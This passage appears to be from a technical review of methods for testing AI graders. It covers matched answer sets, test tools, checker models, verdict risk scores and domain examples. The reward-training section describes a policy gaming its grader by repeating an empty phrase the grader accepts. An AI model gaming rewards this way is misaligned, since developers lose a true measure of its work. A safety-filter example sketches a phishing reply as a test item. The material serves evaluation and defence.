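The harness applies the same list of edits to every grader, although an edit can have opposite effects under different standards. For example, adding a relevant detail should lower a score for concision and raise one for coverage. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) instead uses an AI agent to derive the tests from the grader's specification. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 5, reads the instructions, the code and some example inputs, and lists what the grader should be able to do. For each ability, it writes several "recipes", each pairing an edit with its expected effect on the score, and then produces test cases from them.

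For a toxicity grader, for example, one ability was recognising insults without swear words. The agent took a neutral summary about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence comparing the residents' association to a daycare room. The toxicity score should not fall by more than a small tolerance after this change. This requirement is weak because a grader that always returned the same number would meet it. In SANE, the agent also tests whether a grader uses the range of its scale, which may reveal such a grader.

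Ludwick and Hsiao compared SANE with the RAND harness on graders of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. Both tools used Opus 5 to write tests, without human review. The comparison used a panel of three GPT-5.2 verdicts to decide whether each recipe suited the grader and whether each case followed it. A recipe and its cases counted as a validated test family if at least 6 of 10 sampled cases were valid.

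| | SANE | RAND harness |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes tried, over the five graders | 133 | 35 |
| Recipes that suited the grader | 108 | 25 |
| Validated test families | 77 | 21 |
| Families that exposed at least one fault | 31 | 10 |
| Validated families if all 10 cases must be valid | 22 | 14 |
| Of those, families that exposed a fault | 8 | 7 |

SANE has 77 families, 3.7 times as many as the harness's 21. The difference comes from the number of recipes written, since about the same share survived validation in both tools (58% and 60%). Under the strictest rule, the ratio falls to 1.6, and the two tools have almost the same number of families that find faults. More tests are useful only if they reveal something new, and SANE found faults in the professionalism and toxicity graders, where the harness found none.

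A comparison with human labels is better evidence of SANE's value. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models by the share of SANE's faithfulness tests they passed, and again by how well they separated summaries that people had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful. The SANE ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the ranking based on human labels, compared with 0.10 for the harness's ranking. The result covers only faithfulness, and part of the difference is probably because the SANE ranking used 165 cases and the harness's used 55.

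Neither tool scores matched sets, so neither reports how often a grader correctly grades both a paraphrase and a near-identical wrong answer to the same question. Neither has a standing test for empty answers or swapped references, although SANE's agent might write one for a particular grader. They also don't test whether a grader makes errors at the same rate on answers from different models, which matters for rankings.

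A small check of both requirements is possible without either tool. For *SLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of summaries of computer-system incidents, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 rephrase all 90 reference summaries, and they also produced versions with similar wording but a different meaning. Two graders gave the rephrased summaries an average of 0.99 and the altered ones 0.17, which is good evidence that the graders weren't just matching words. The averages don't show how many altered summaries got high scores, and the researchers checked only ten rephrasings by hand.

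### When the test is wrong

A faulty test item looks like a grader's mistake in the results. If the answer meant to be wrong is actually correct in 10 of 100 sets, a perfect grader passes only 90 sets, and a grader that passes all 100 has made ten errors.

Such items are common. Of the 288 edits that Chen and colleagues intended as overclaiming, people confirmed 246. Among the 45 that restated a single observation as a general property, they confirmed only 26. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, reports a similar problem in tests of language models on tasks such as judging a text's sentiment. His group ran about 560,000 tests and found violations in 18%. Of the 937 violations they read, about 62% were real faults. If that sample was typical, the true failure rate was closer to 11%.

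Better instructions to the model that writes the edits may not be enough. Chen and colleagues revised their prompt three times but could not stop the model from padding sentences with phrases that asserted something new. A simple program that searched for a list of such phrases worked much better, and the share of padded sentences whose meaning people thought had changed fell from 67% to 11%.

Even after this improvement, the annotators disagreed about the padding. Their instructions had not settled whether describing a named thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims. One annotator thought it did and marked 32 of 46 items that way, while the other two almost never did. When careful people disagree like this, no verdict is clearly correct, so it would be unfair to count the set against the grader. But dropping every disputed set would remove many of the hardest cases. Developers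 should leave disputed sets out of the main score and report them separately, with the human verdicts, so that others can see which reading the grader follows.

### Letting models check the test

Having a language model check the items would save a lot of work, and both SANE and the RAND harness allow it. But the checker may share the weaknesses of the graders under test.

In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) studied this danger in tests of grammar. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, only one of which is meant to be acceptable. They used 348 English pairs, each judged by about 20 people, and 1,693 Quebec French pairs, each judged by 12. Some labels were doubtful because at most half of the people chose the sentence meant to be acceptable. Three models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6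 Luna, then chose the better sentence in each pair.

On the English pairs, the models agreed with the human majority 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs with doubtful labels, while a single person caught 47%. Most labels were sound, so a checker could reach high agreement by almost always accepting the label. These catch rates are imprecise because only 19 English pairs had doubtful labels. When the models rated each sentence separately, they caught 38% to 52% of the doubtful pairs but rejected many more good ones.

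The models' false alarms were also more common on pairs that other models got wrong. Tang and Qu gave the pairs to ten small open models and looked only at pairs whose labels most people supported. The open models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on the pairs that the main checker had rejected than on those it had accepted. Part of this gap arises because rejected pairs are harder, since pairs rejected by a single person also showed a gap of 13.7 points. But all seven ways of using the models as checkers produced a larger gap than one person did. Deleting the pairs that the main checker rejected raised the open models' accuracy by 5.6 points more than deleting the same number at random, but barely changed their ranking.

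These experiments concern grammar, but the same thing could happen with matched sets used to test graders. Suppose a wrong answer differs from the correct one only in dropping the word "may". A checker that misses such changes would report that the edit had failed, and the developer would delete the set. The test would then contain only changes that models can detect, and the graders' scores would rise.

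*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) shows another drawback of automatic checking. Two models checked edits meant to change the opinion of the food or the service in restaurant reviews. They rejected 84% of the edits that people judged to have failed, but also half of those that people judged to have succeeded. They also accepted between 52% and 88% of edits in which the researchers had deliberately made a minor change of fact. The checking rule was designed to allow small changes, but in a matched set, a small change of fact may be the only difference between a correct answer and a wrong one.

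Tang and Qu recommend sending the items that a model rejects to people instead of deleting them, and having several people judge each item. Someone should also read a sample of the accepted items to find faults the model missed. Chen and colleagues used unrelated models to write, check and grade the edits, and did not tell their three annotators which sentence had been edited. Human labelling is practical for a test of modest size. Human graders needed a minute per answer in the study by Chandak and colleagues. At that rate, three people could each label the 300 non-empty answers in 100 sets in a combined 15 hours.

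### How far to trust one verdict

A matched-set score measures a grader's average behaviour, so a lawyer can't tell from it whether to trust the grader's verdict on a particular answer. Even a unanimous panel can be wrong, because graders can share errors.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, propose a risk score for individual verdicts that needs no human labels. It combines up to three warning signs:

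- the panel as a whole has no clear preference
- individual graders are unsure, or their confidence differs from what the other graders' verdicts would predict
- verdicts change when the two answers swap places or the rubric's wording changes

The method converts each sign into a percentile z between 0 and 1, by comparing the item with a reference group of other items. The risk score is then

risk = 1 − [(1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)]^(1/3)

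A single very high percentile is enough to produce a high risk score. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, every grader chose the same reply, but people had preferred the other. The first two percentiles were unremarkable at 0.65 and 0.48. The third was almost 1 because the graders' preferences were unusually sensitive to the conditions, and the risk score was 0.97.

Across five benchmarks, the majority verdict was wrong on 19% to 37% of items. In the half of items with the lowest risk scores, it was wrong on 6% to 24%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the error rate fell from 27% to 14.7%. A simpler measure, the uncertainty in the panel's average probability, achieved most of this gain, lowering the error rate to 17.4%.

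The score can help people decide which verdicts to review first, but it doesn't guarantee that a verdict is right. It only ranks items relative to one another, and graders that consistently make the same mistake will show none of the warning signs. Ba and colleagues also warn about shared biases. The method also needs the probabilities that models assign to their verdicts, which some commercial providers don't disclose.

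Developers could also use matched sets for a check that Ba and colleagues did not test. They would write two versions of the actual answer, one that paraphrases it and one that damages its most important claim, and grade both. If the grader passed the original answer and also passes the damaged version, it probably did not base its verdict on that claim.

### Four domains

The wrong answer in a matched set should contain a mistake that matters in its field. The table gives an example set for each of three domains. The dose question assumes a reference of 4 g in 24 hours for a healthy adult, and the legal question assumes a statute that protects people who deal with a company in good faith.

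| Question | Correct | Paraphrase | Wrong, in nearly the same words | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof step: what follows if ab = ac for real numbers? | "a(b − c) = 0, so a = 0 or b = c." | "Factoring gives a(b − c) = 0, so b equals c unless a is zero." | "a(b − c) = 0, so a = 0 and b = c." | "We factor the equation and draw the conclusion." |
| Drug dose: how much paracetamol may the patient take? | "At most 4 g in 24 hours." | "No more than eight 500 mg tablets in any 24-hour period." | "At most 4 g in 12 hours." | "The right dose depends on several factors." |
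| Legal exception: does a contract bind a company if its director had no authority to sign? | "No, unless the other party acted in good faith." | "Only if the other side dealt with the company in good faith." | "No, even if the other party acted in good faith." | "It depends on the law and the facts." |

Replacing "or" with "and" in the proof makes the step false, as a = b = c = 1 shows. A test of whole proofs should also include a valid proof that uses a different method, because graders sometimes mark down unconventional solutions and a paraphrase would not reveal this.

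Swapped references need care in the dose example, because a developer may not want a grader to follow a reference that gives a dangerous dose. In that case, the correct response to the swapped reference is to report a conflict, and test designers should specify this in advance.

For the legal question, the grader needs both the general rule and the exception. Thai examiners disagreed about how to mark answers that reached the right conclusion without mentioning good faith. Such an answer would make a useful fifth item, but only after examiners have agreed how to mark it.

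Safety graders need a different set of test replies, because an empty reply is harmless and a filter that labels everything safe would grade it correctly. The first reply could be one that only describes harm: "The attacker emailed staff a copy of the bank's login page and collected their passwords." The second, a paraphrase, might say that staff typed their passwords into a counterfeit bank page that arrived by email. Both are safe. The third is harmful but has nearly the same wording as the first. It says "Email staff this copy of the bank's login page and collect their passwords" and supplies a working page. The fourth, which replaces the empty reply, contains the same instructions and page inside a short story.

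The right labels are safe, safe, harmful and harmful. A filter that labels everything safe doesn't pass the set because it gets only half of them right, and the same is true of a filter that flags everything because of the words "login page" and "passwords".

### What each use requires

For training rewards, the most important result is how often a grader passes wrong and empty answers, especially ones a policy could repeat on every question. Developers should report the highest pass rate among empty phrases, not the average, because a policy can learn to repeat whichever phrase passes most often.

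The acceptance rate at which an empty phrase becomes dangerous depends on how much reward the policy can earn by trying to solve the problems. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct answers and 10% of ordinary wrong ones. A policy that solves only 5% of a set of hard problems then earns an average reward of 0.14, slightly less than the 0.15 it would earn by always giving an empty phrase that the grader accepts 15% of the time. The developer should also build new test sets from the policy's highest-scoring answers during training, since the policy may find replies that nobody thought to test.

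Benchmarks can use graders that make more errors, provided that the error rates are the same for every model being compared or the developer measures them for each. The sets should therefore start from each model's real answers, in its own style. It takes many sets to show that two error rates are equal. If a grader fails 5 of 100 sets built from each of two models' answers, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points. A test of this size can reveal a large bias but can't separate two models whose scores are two points apart.

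Safety filters need a low miss rate that stays low when the style of a harmful reply changes. Developers should report misses, alongside any flip rates, separately for plain replies, stories, news reports and replies that begin with an apology. They should also use the descriptive replies in the same sets to measure false alarms. A filter that catches every harmful story by flagging every mention of a stolen password would also block harmless news reports and security advice.
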